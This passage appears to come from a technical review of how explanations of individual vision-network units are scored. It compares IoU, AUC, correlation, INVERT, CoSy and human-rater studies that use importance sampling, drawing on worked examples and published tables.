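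The paper doesn't explain this result, but it could come from a very strict activity cut-off. When a label covers far more inputs than the unit is active on, the IoU nearly equals precision, so deleting labels hardly changes it. For the toy unit, deleting half of the "outdoors" labels lowers the IoU only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The IoU results in the problem setting do resemble those for precision, which fell for 48.1% of units.

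In two of the eight settings, both with hidden-layer units, Oikarinen and colleagues also took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which somewhat favors IoU.

Randomly deleting labels only crudely imitates a narrower concept, so they repeated the tests on one network with real categories from WordNet. They call the results "essentially identical". The verdicts were the same, but AUC fell for 52% of units with a real broader category and only 17% with random extra labels, so the random version is evidently harsher on some metrics.

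These experiments ignore location within the image. The image settings use one label and one activation per image, so the IoU that passed the checks counts images rather than pixels. IoU is computed the same way for pixels, but random labels would then be scattered dots, which no real concept resembles. A real error is more likely to add a connected region, such as the wall behind a painting. Enlarging the activation grid tends to spread the unit's active area onto such neighbouring regions, so the extra labels might lower the IoU less than scattered ones would.

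### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Recall and precision fail by definition. Most of the others fail only when the concept is rare. This table shows how far the score falls for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

| Metric and test | Concept in 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Missing Labels | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Mean activation difference, Missing Labels | 0.035 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
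| AUC, Extra Labels | 0.084 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 |
| Correlation, Missing Labels | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| IoU, either test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images show a concept, and the unit is active on exactly those. Deleting half the labels leaves 500 labelled images, all active, so their mean activation doesn't change. The other 500 join the 99,000 inactive images and hardly raise that group's mean, so the difference between the means stays nearly the same.

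AUC has the same weakness in the other direction. Doubling the labels adds wrong labels to 1,000 of the 99,000 inactive images. A randomly chosen inactive image still has no label 99% of the time, so comparing it with an active image nearly always ranks the two correctly. IoU, F1 and AUPRC avoid the problem because the many inputs that are neither active nor labelled don't raise their scores.

The real units show the same pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues kept only bird attributes that appear in at least 5% of the photographs, and with these attributes AUC fell on the Extra Labels test for 100% of units in one network and 91% in the other. In the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, AUC fell by enough to count for only 30% of units. It usually falls in that network too, but by very little. Lowering the cut-off for counting a fall from 0.001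 to 0.0001 raises the share to about 85%.

Researchers who study units using the top 0.5% of activations are therefore working in the range where AUC and mean activation difference are least sensitive. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on these metrics alone. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports an AUC and a mean activation alongside a correlation, which fits that advice.

### Units whose concept is known

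Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a second experiment. In a classifier's final layer, each unit is trained to detect one class, so its correct explanation is known in advance. They scored over a million unit-explanation pairs with each metric, then measured how well it separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, again using AUPRC but this time over pairs. The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and close to 0 for random scores.

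According to the caption of the paper's results table, the averages cover eight settings, but the appendix lists ten for this experiment, and the published averages match those ten. The eight settings are the ones used in the sanity checks. The last two columns here show the same ImageNet classifier, first with its 1,000 classes and then with 400 broader categories added, each with its own unit.

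| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 | 0.9989 | 0.8839 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| AUC | 0.7652 | 0.9974 | 0.7139 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.6952 | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
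| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |

IoU and F1 share a row because they always rank the pairs in the same order.

Nearly any metric works when the concepts are only ImageNet classes, because a wrong class shares no images with the right one. Adding "animal" to a list that contains "dog" makes recall almost useless, since both labels cover everything that activates a dog unit. Comparing metrics on a list without overlapping concepts would miss this problem. Broden includes overlapping concepts, and compositional formulas overlap even more.

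On average, precision scores only 0.01 below IoU, although it failed a sanity check. So this experiment is good evidence against recall but gives little basis for choosing between precision and IoU. Final-layer units may also differ from hidden ones, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these results.

Correlation has the highest average. The paper suggests that metrics using the full activation values do better because a yes-or-no cut-off discards information. A single cut-off is also unlikely to suit every unit. However, AUPRC came first in the three ImageNet and Places365 settings where a model supplied the labels. This could matter for explanations built on a segmentation model's masks, although those three settings used whole-image labels.

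Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither sanity check reveals. In this experiment, adding 1 to every activation of a network's concept units cut the cosine score from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores didn't change. The added constant doesn't change what a unit detects, and the next layer could cancel it. Correlation is safer than cosine similarity because it subtracts the mean first.

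### The same shares under other names

Recall and precision already have other names in the literature on compositional explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin use one pair of names, as do La Rosa and colleagues. Yan and colleagues swap the names used in the 2025 framework, though the same three people wrote both papers.

| Numerator: pixels or images both active and labelled | La Rosa and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
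|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by all active ones | Activation Coverage | Recall | Precision |
| Divided by all labelled ones | Detection Accuracy, pixel form | Precision | Recall |

Activation Coverage therefore fails the Extra Labels test, and the pixel form of Detection Accuracy fails the Missing Labels test. The same biases gave "outdoors" and "umpire's chair" the top scores for the toy unit.

The image form of Detection Accuracy wasn't among the 18 metrics, but it would fail the Missing Labels test for the same reason as the pixel form. If half of the tennis court images lose their label at random, the unit's activation still overlaps the court in about 60% of the images that keep the label.

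In simulations by Yan and colleagues, recall, another name for Detection Accuracy, was much less reliable than IoU when the concept was rare. In one simulation, the concept appears in 0.1% of images and the unit is active on 5% of all images. With a dataset of 10,000 images, recall would depend entirely on the about ten images that contain the concept, while IoU would depend on about 500.

Combining two metrics that fail in opposite directions often gives one that passes. F1 is the best-known example. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC. It passed on simulated units but fell slightly short of 90% on one group of real units.

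### Does IoU still reward length?

Makinwa and colleagues proposed Detection Accuracy partly because IoU rises as formulas get longer. Their criticism and the sanity checks are both right, because the Extra Labels test adds labels at random, while a search for formulas selects additions that raise the score.

In both kinds of addition, new pixels raise the IoU when their ratio of active to inactive pixels is higher than the current IoU. "Baseball field" met this condition for the toy unit, but randomly added labels have a ratio of about 0.003, far below the IoU of 0.154.

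The tests also take the correct concept as given and compare it only with worse ones, so they can't show whether a better match justifies seven more words. "Dog OR cat" labels the same three photographs as "pet", so all 18 metrics would give the two explanations the same score, although "pet" is shorter and probably clearer. Favoring shorter explanations requires something beyond the two lists, such as a fixed penalty for each added concept.

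The rule also shows that IoU can fail the Extra Labels test outright when the activation range is wide. In the earlier example, the range covers 20,000 of 100,000 pixels and includes all 1,000 pixels of a label, so the IoU is 0.05. About 19% of the unlabelled pixels are active, so doubling the labels at random raises the IoU to 0.057. This failure couldn't appear in the simulated units, because their labels matched their activity perfectly.

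The lowest activation range of La Rosa and colleagues may be a real case. If it covers about a third of all pixels, as its scores suggest, a label attached to every pixel would have an IoU of about 0.33, while the formulas for that range have an average IoU of 0.27.

Correlation doesn't have this problem. If a concept with yes-or-no labels covers a share *q* of the inputs, doubling the labels at random multiplies the correlation, on average over a large dataset, by

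$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 2q}{2(1 - q)}}$$

This factor is never above 0.71, and it doesn't depend on the width of the range or the quality of the explanation. In the wide-range example, the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Deleting half the labels also multiplies the correlation by at most 0.71. Researchers could compute a pixel-by-pixel correlation between the activation map and a formula's mask, without a cut-off, and report it next to the IoU.

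## Scoring without pixel labels: INVERT and CoSy

A correlation over pixels still requires a mask for every concept. Many labelled datasets only record which concepts an image contains. Many units, including those in a classifier's final layer, also return one number per image, so they have no grid of activations to compare with a mask. INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf and colleagues introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, therefore builds its formulas from labels for whole images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) needs no labels, because it generates images from the text of an explanation and checks whether the unit responds to them.

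### Ranking images by activation

INVERT first reduces the unit's output to one number per image, usually the average over the grid. It then forms every pair of one image with the concept and one without, and counts how often the image with the concept has the higher activation:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

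Suppose a unit has activations of 0.9 and 0.4 on two images of a tennis court, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three images without one. Pairing each court image with each of the others gives six pairs. The court image has the higher activation in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Random activations would give 0.5 on average. The score needs no threshold for what counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues call it "inverse AUC", because their plain "AUC" uses the label to predict the unit's activity.

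INVERT uses a beam search like that of Mu and Andreas, but its formulas can also start with a negated concept or add one with OR. The share of images a formula covers must be between α and β, which default to 0 and 50%. The upper limit excludes formulas such as "NOT tennis court", which would cover nearly every image.

The operators also have a different meaning when labels apply to whole images. The formula "bed AND lamp" then covers every photograph that contains both objects, whereas with pixel labels it covers nothing, because no pixel shows both.

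### Why INVERT needs a limit on rarity

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories from WordNet. In four networks, units generally reached their highest AUC with a single class. This is expected, because joining two classes that share no images roughly averages their AUCs, as it does their Detection Accuracy scores.

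Raising α pushes the search toward broader formulas. For unit 88 of a ResNet-18, the search found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. With α at 0.5%, the formula became "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup", with an AUC of 0.92. With α at 1%, it combined public transport and motor vehicles but excluded cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Bykov and colleagues call this the "simplicity-precision tradeoff". The AUC can't show which of the three formulas describes the unit best, so the result depends on the α that the researcher chooses.

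Like the airplane unit's balanced accuracy, an AUC of 0.96 is compatible with many false alarms. The three kinds of vehicle appear in about 150 images. On average, about 2,000 of the other images (4%) activate the unit more strongly than a given vehicle image does.

INVERT also reports a significance test. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. For one unit of a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. Bykov and colleagues present the test as an advantage over IoU, since IoU scores are often so small that they might be due to chance.

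But like the chance baseline of Chung and colleagues, the test assumes a label chosen in advance, and INVERT applies it to the best label found by a search. If a unit's activations were unrelated to the 1,000 classes, its best class would still have an AUC of about 0.63 and a p-value of about 0.001. INVERT's explanations often score far above 0.63, so they are probably not due to chance, but the standard p-value cut-off of 0.05 is much too easy to pass.

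### INVERT against the mask-based methods

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the units, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. This comparison is unfair to Network Dissection because each output unit gives one number per image, so the threshold can only mark a whole image as active or inactive. The masks also came from rectangles drawn around the objects. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have a location, INVERT did about as well as Network Dissection, although it used no masks. Both methods named 95.24% of the units correctly on one network. On the other, INVERT named 98.77% correctly and Network Dissection 95.06%.

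INVERT's labels also carried over to new photographs. Bykov and colleagues took 46 object classes from another image collection, picked the unit with the highest AUC for the ImageNet concept closest to each class, and used these units directly as a classifier. The classifier was right for 40% to 63% of the images, depending on the network, where chance is about 2%. A classifier trained on the same layer reached 92% to 98%.

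INVERT was faster than compositional explanations in a test on 2,048 units, because it combines one yes-or-no value per image instead of a whole mask. The compositional explanations in that test were found with ordinary beam search, and the guided searches developed since then are much faster.

In the most useful comparison, which is in an appendix, Bykov and colleagues scored both kinds of explanation with both metrics, using ADE20K images and networks trained on Places365. The mask-based explanations of length 1 come from Network Dissection, and those of length 3 come from the compositional search.

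| Layer | Length | INVERT: IoU | INVERT: AUC | Mask-based: IoU | Mask-based: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.896 | 0.058 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.085 | 0.818 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.883 | 0.012 | 0.555 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.024 | 0.571 |
| DenseNet-161, last layer | 1 | 0.002 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.745 |
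| DenseNet-161, last layer | 3 | 0.004 | 0.997 | 0.050 | 0.713 |

In every row, each method scores highest on the metric it maximises. IoU and AUC also rank concepts quite differently for a given unit. Among concepts with an IoU above zero, the correlation between the two metrics was only 0.34 in ResNet-18's layer 4 and 0.24 in layer 3.

INVERT's near-perfect AUCs for longer formulas are suspicious. They already reach 0.997 at length 2 in ResNet-18's layer 4, most likely because AND can single out one image. Suppose two labels appear together in only one of a dataset's 10,000 images, and that image activates the unit more than all but 29 others. The formula joining the two labels with AND then has an AUC of 0.997, even if the unit has nothing to do with either label. ADE20K's images carry many labels each, so it has many such pairs, and the default α of 0 allows them. Singling out an image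 this way is much harder in ImageNet, where classes never share an image.

Formulas that cover so few images can't have a high IoU either. Some of INVERT's formulas may have an IoU of zero because their concepts appear in the same images but never on the same pixels.

The methods also define a strong response differently. For one unit in ResNet-18's layer 3, "car" scored highest by IoU and "ocean" by AUC. "Ocean" had an IoU of zero, although ocean photographs had some of the highest average activations. This can happen because INVERT averages over the grid. If a unit has an activation of 10 in one of 49 cells and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.20. A weak activation of 0.5 in every cell gives a higher average, but may never reach the top 0.5% of activations used to compute IoU. Bykov and colleagues take such cases as evidence against IoU, but they are equally good evidence that averaging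 hides strong responses to small objects.

### Testing a text on generated images

INVERT still needs labels, so it can't score a phrase that nobody has used as a label. CoSy can score any phrase that an image generator can draw. By default, it has Stable Diffusion XL generate 50 images from the words "realistic photo of a close up of" and the explanation. The network then processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, normally the validation images of its own dataset. CoSy averages the unit's activation over the grid for each image and compares the two sets by AUC and by mean activation difference (MAD):

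$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

A MAD of 3 means that, on average, the generated images activate the unit three standard deviations more than the control images do. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same name for the difference in average activation without dividing it by the standard deviation.

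Kopf and colleagues first checked whether networks respond to generated images as they do to real ones. Output units of four ImageNet classifiers responded slightly more strongly to generated images of their class than to real ones, but the two distributions of responses overlapped substantially. They then compared the scores of correct and random labels for 50 output units per network.

| Network | AUC: correct label | AUC: random label | MAD: correct label | MAD: random label |
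|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The AUC of the correct labels also barely changed when Kopf and colleagues repeated the image generation for six classes with ten random seeds.

The random labels' AUCs vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. All 50 images come from one prompt and look alike, so they tend to activate a unit to a similar degree. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one random label in six would score above 0.68, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is weak evidence. The check also doesn't show whether CoSy can separate close labels such as "dog" and "pet", because a random label is usually completely wrong.

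### The benchmark

Kopf and colleagues compared INVERT with MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. MILAN produces free-text descriptions with a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect chooses from the 20,000 most common English words and the dataset's own labels, using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The table gives the average scores for 50 random units near the end of each network.

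| Network and training data | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT | MAD: MILAN | MAD: CLIP-Dissect | MAD: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
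| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

On the four convolutional networks, INVERT's AUC is equal or higher, and CLIP-Dissect's MAD is higher. The AUC differences are at most 0.03, which is too small to matter with 50 units. The clear differences are on the two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINO, and they favour different methods. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may favour INVERT, which maximises AUC when it chooses a label. CoSy also shares three of its six authors with the INVERT paper. The methods produced their explanations from training images, and the control images came from the validation set, so no method benefited from having seen the test images.

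MILAN does badly everywhere, but this may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN often returns phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into images. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable, so the difficulty is partly a fault of the explanation. That is fair for "similar patterns" but not for "white areas", which a person can easily check against a photograph.

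The same uncertainty affects their result for lower layers. In a ResNet-18, all methods scored lower in the early layers, more clearly by MAD than by AUC, although INVERT and CLIP-Dissect stayed fairly high. Kopf and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle to explain these units, and show examples of units that detect a simple pattern but are labelled as a complex object. This conclusion is supported by an earlier finding that human raters approved fewer of Network Dissection's labels in AlexNet's early layers. But early units often respond to colours and textures, and a correct description such as "diagonal stripes" might get a low score because the generator draws it badly.

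FALCON, which uses CLIP to match parts of a unit's most activating images with captions, scored close to chance in this experiment. It normally filters out most units, but Kopf and colleagues switched off this filter so that they could sample units at random. In a separate test on the 27 units in layers 2 to 4 that pass the filter, FALCON still scored lower than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

CoSy's benchmark doesn't cover logical formulas. Kopf and colleagues describe compositional explanations but don't score them, and they ran INVERT only at length 1. It isn't obvious how to extend the test to formulas. Given "tennis court OR baseball field", an image generator might draw either one, or both in the same picture, and "AND NOT blue" might make it more likely to draw something blue. A researcher could generate images of tennis courts and baseball fields separately and pool them, but this would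 bring back the averaging problem. With equal numbers of each, the AUC would be exactly the average of the two separate AUCs.

### The bias towards narrow explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues raise a more general objection to evaluation with generated images. CoSy treats the generated images as having the concept and the control images as lacking it, but some control images do show the concept, so their labels are missing. Researchers therefore have to use scores that missing labels barely affect, such as CoSy's AUC and MAD. That insensitivity makes the scores fail the Missing Labels test, so they can't penalise an explanation for being too narrow.

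Suppose a unit responds only to pets, and more strongly to dogs than to cats. The control set contains 100 dogs, 100 cats and 800 other images. A generated dog activates the unit more than the 800 other images, all the cats and about half of the control dogs do, so "dog" has an AUC of 0.95. A generated cat activates it more than the 800 other images and about half of the control cats do, so "cat" scores 0.85. If the prompt "pet" produces equal numbers of dogs and cats, it scores 0.90. CoSy would therefore rank "dog" above "pet", although "pet" is the correct description.

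Generated images may also hide the opposite error. If the prompt "animal" mostly produced dogs, "animal" would score well for a unit that responds only to dogs. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and all the broader categories above them, up to "entity", and found that images from a broad word resembled each other about as much as images from a specific one. This suggests that the generator draws a narrow selection of a broad category, although two starting words are weak evidence. With the default prompt, generated images of an ImageNet class also have an average CLIP similarity of 0.89 to each other, compared with 0.72 to real photographs of the same class.

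Oikarinen and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to use generated images only to measure precision, the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, and to measure recall on real photographs with human raters or a labelling model. Precision and recall can be combined into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023. Oikarinen and colleagues also list a 2025 study of image models by Srinivas and colleagues, which uses generated images to measure precision and human raters to measure a score close to recall.

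Another remedy is to have a model label every image, including the control images. This would fill in the missing labels and allow scores such as correlation, but it would also add the labelling model's mistakes. A third remedy is to use the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC, which came close to passing both sanity checks. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well this score separated correct from incorrect labels for the output units of an ImageNet classifier.

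| Score | True labels | Labels from a model |
|---|---|---|
| CoSy's AUC (inverse AUC) | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Harmonic mean of both | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The combination does much better than either AUC alone with true labels, but slightly worse than plain AUC with a model's labels. Correlation does better than the combination in both columns, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the combination once every image has a label.

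Klotz and colleagues avoid the problem of missing labels in another way, by using an editing model to remove the concept from the control image. Their edited image pairs still don't expose explanations that are too narrow, though. Removing the dog from a photograph would switch off the pet unit, so "dog" would still pass.

### Can the two families be compared?

Without masks, researchers can explain units in any architecture and add new concepts easily. INVERT labeled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit feeds into the network's class "carton", so the new label revealed a dependence on watermarks. Overlaying text on 50 images takes far less work than drawing masks. CoSy doesn't need these images, but at the reported speed of 12 minutes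 for three prompts on three graphics cards, testing 512 different explanations would take about 34 hours.

INVERT and CoSy don't use the location of a unit's activation within an image. If every bedroom photograph contains a bed and a lamp, and no other photograph contains either, INVERT gives "bedroom", "bed" and "lamp" the same score, wherever the unit fires. Pixel masks would distinguish the three concepts. CoSy can sometimes distinguish them too, if its generator produces a lamp without the rest of the bedroom.

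La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) write that explanation methods that can't measure spatial alignment are traditionally seen as "complementary rather than competing" with compositional explanations. They add that researchers don't compare the two and have no established protocol for doing so. They left other open-vocabulary methods out of their experiments because evaluating them fairly would require substantial adaptations.

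INVERT belongs to the other family because it relates a concept's presence in an image to a unit's activation. Its 2023 appendix had already scored both kinds of explanation by both metrics, so the claim that researchers don't compare them is too strong. But the comparison supports the claim about protocols, because each method scored better on its own metric and the experiment gave no way to choose between the metrics. "Complementary" is also fair, since IoU and AUC agree only weakly.

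Complementary methods can still give competing explanations. If one method labels a unit "car" and another labels it "ocean", at least one description is incomplete. Testing both on the same images is also easier than La Rosa and Gilpin suggest. Researchers can turn a mask-based formula into a whole-image label by counting every image in which its mask isn't empty. They can then compute a correlation for both explanations, which neither method maximises. They could also turn whole-image labels into masks with La Rosa and Gilpin's own framework, since an open-vocabulary segmentation model can produce a mask for many of the words that CLIP-Dissect returns. The main obstacle is that some units have no grid, so they have no firing location to compare with a mask.

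## Human raters as judges of explanations

A correlation over whole images can compare explanations from both families, but someone has to decide whether each image shows the described concept. People can do this for any phrase they understand, without a fixed list of labels or an image generator. Most studies with human raters instead show them the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits.

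### Why "animal" passes for a dog unit

Suppose a unit responds only to dogs. Its 15 most activating images all show dogs, so raters will approve "animal" for all 15, just as they would "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues showed that testing an explanation only on highly activating images measures only recall, so it can't penalise an explanation for being too general. The raters who judged Network Dissection's labels in 2017 and the 100 participants in the open-vocabulary study also saw only highly activating images or regions.

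The error shows up once the test includes other images. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 images has 100 dogs and 300 other animals, and the unit outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Its activations then have a correlation of 1 with the label "dog" but only 0.41 with "animal".

### Asking about images instead of units

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, set out to estimate this correlation over a whole dataset using human labels. The revised version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. Its raters see a phrase and 15 images, and select the images that show what the phrase describes. They do not judge the unit themselves; the researchers compare their answers with its activations.

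Labelling every image this way is expensive. A task of 15 images costs 6 cents, so three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost $600 for one explanation of one unit. Evaluating a few thousand units could cost about a million dollars.

A random sample would be cheaper but would usually miss rare concepts. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so about five in six random samples of 180 images would contain no images from a given class.

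### Importance sampling

The researchers instead show raters the images that affect the correlation most, then correct for having chosen them. The correlation is the average, over all images, of the product

$$\bar{a}_i \cdot \bar{c}_i$$

where *a* is the activation, *c* is the label, and the bars mean that each has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate varies least if the probability of drawing an image is proportional to the size of this product. But the labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, supplies a guess. The actual probabilities are

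$$q(x) = 0.8 \, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2 \, p(x)$$

where *p(x)* is the probability under ordinary random sampling. Each rated image then gets the weight *p(x)/q(x)*. The second term ensures that images SigLIP considers irrelevant still have a chance of appearing, and it keeps every weight at or below 5.

In a simplified example, a model flags 200 of 10,000 images as likely tennis courts, and the budget covers ratings for 100 of these and 100 others. A random sample of 200 images would include about four flagged images and 196 others, so each flagged image gets a weight of 4/100 and each of the others gets 196/100.

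| Group | Images in the dataset | Images shown | Weight | Rated "tennis court" | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 0.04 | 80 | 3.20 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 100 | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 |

Without the weights, 81 of the 200 images are tennis courts, or 40.5%. With them, the weighted count is 5.16 out of 200, or 2.6%. This matches a direct estimate, in which 80% of the flagged images and 1% of the others are tennis courts, for a total of 258 in 10,000 images.

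The same weights apply to the correlation. Suppose the unit is active on 200 of the 10,000 images, which researchers can count without raters. It is active on 60 of the 80 flagged courts and inactive on the unflagged one. The estimated correlation is then 0.52, but it would have been 0.66 if the rater had not selected the unflagged image. A single mistake on a heavily weighted image can therefore change the result considerably.

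*Beyond Top Activations* reports that importance sampling needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. It helps most with concepts that SigLIP recognises well, which a model could have labelled without human raters. With 180 images per unit, the average relative error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for the roughly half of tested concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than chance, the error stayed at 27%.

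### Combining unreliable ratings

Raters on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Speed may be one reason, since a task of 15 images took around 15 seconds in the researchers' own tests.

For rare concepts, such errors can far outnumber the correct labels. If raters made random errors at this rate on every image, a majority vote of three would still be wrong 13% of the time. For a class with 50 images among 50,000, the vote would correctly label about 43 images and wrongly assign about 6,700 others to the class. Even a unit that detected the class perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.07 with these labels. Real errors are probably less damaging, because few people would mistake a kitchen for a tennis court.

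The study therefore replaces the majority vote with an estimate of the probability that the concept is present. It starts from a prior probability and updates it with each rating using Bayes' rule. If all raters err independently at rate η, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{ratings})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{ratings})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \left( \frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

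With η at 23%, each additional "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3. The prior can be 5% for every image or come from SigLIP. This table applies the rule to three ratings, with two invented SigLIP priors.

| "Yes" ratings | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 90% | SigLIP prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Present | 0.66 | 0.997 | 0.27 |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
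| 1 of 3 | Absent | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| 0 of 3 | Absent | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |

With the 5% prior, two votes out of three aren't enough to make a rare concept likely. A SigLIP prior of 90% outweighs two raters who say the concept is absent, and a SigLIP prior of 1% outweighs three who say it is present.

This aggregation reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques reduce the cost of the whole study by a factor of about 40, to $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost an estimated $90,000 or so, and labelling everything would have cost far more. The 2025 workshop abstract gave savings of about 30 times from sampling and 5 times from aggregation, but the CVPR text replaces those figures.

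The remaining error is substantial. In a validation test on ten ResNet-50 units, with ImageNet's own labels as the reference, the expected error in each correlation at the chosen budget was about 20% using the SigLIP prior and 25% using the 5% prior. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, and the study could afford only 540. At that budget, replacing SigLIP with people would have made the labels less accurate, at least for ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognizes well.

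### Linear Explanations come first

The main study covered 100 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. It compared five explanation methods on these units, giving 1,000 pairs of a unit and an explanation. Each pair was tested on 180 images, with three raters per image.

Linear Explanations, a method from 2024, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts that predicts how strongly the unit responds, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. For this study, the researchers limited it to one concept per unit, which is also what CLIP-Dissect and INVERT gave. The other two methods, DnD and MAIA, use language models to write free-form descriptions, and MAIA also runs its own experiments on the unit. The table gives the mean correlations with each prior.

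| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ViT-B/16, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations has the highest score in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the prior. On ViT-B/16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 with the SigLIP prior and only 0.008 with the 5% prior. With the 5% prior, this lead isn't statistically significant for either network. The SigLIP prior may favor Linear Explanations because the tested version also uses a SigLIP model to choose its concepts. If that model mistakes wolves for dogs, a related model in the prior may make the same mistake and raise the explanation's score.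 Linear Explanations still ranked first with a prior from SigLIP 2, but SigLIP 2 is SigLIP's successor and may share its errors.

The metric may also favour Linear Explanations. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the result to the method being the only one tested that tries to explain the entire range of activations, which is an advantage if the goal is to describe all of a unit's behaviour. But when a linear fit uses one concept, the concept that minimises the squared error is the one that correlates most strongly with the unit's activations. The method would then be choosing its explanation by nearly the same quantity that the study uses to judge it, much as compositional explanations are both chosen and judged by IoU. Using human labels and correcting for SigLIP's choice of images makes the test more independent, but the study still scores explanations by correlation.

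A conflict of interest is a less likely explanation. Two of the study's four authors developed Linear Explanations, but members of the same group also worked on CLIP-Dissect and DnD, and DnD did poorly.

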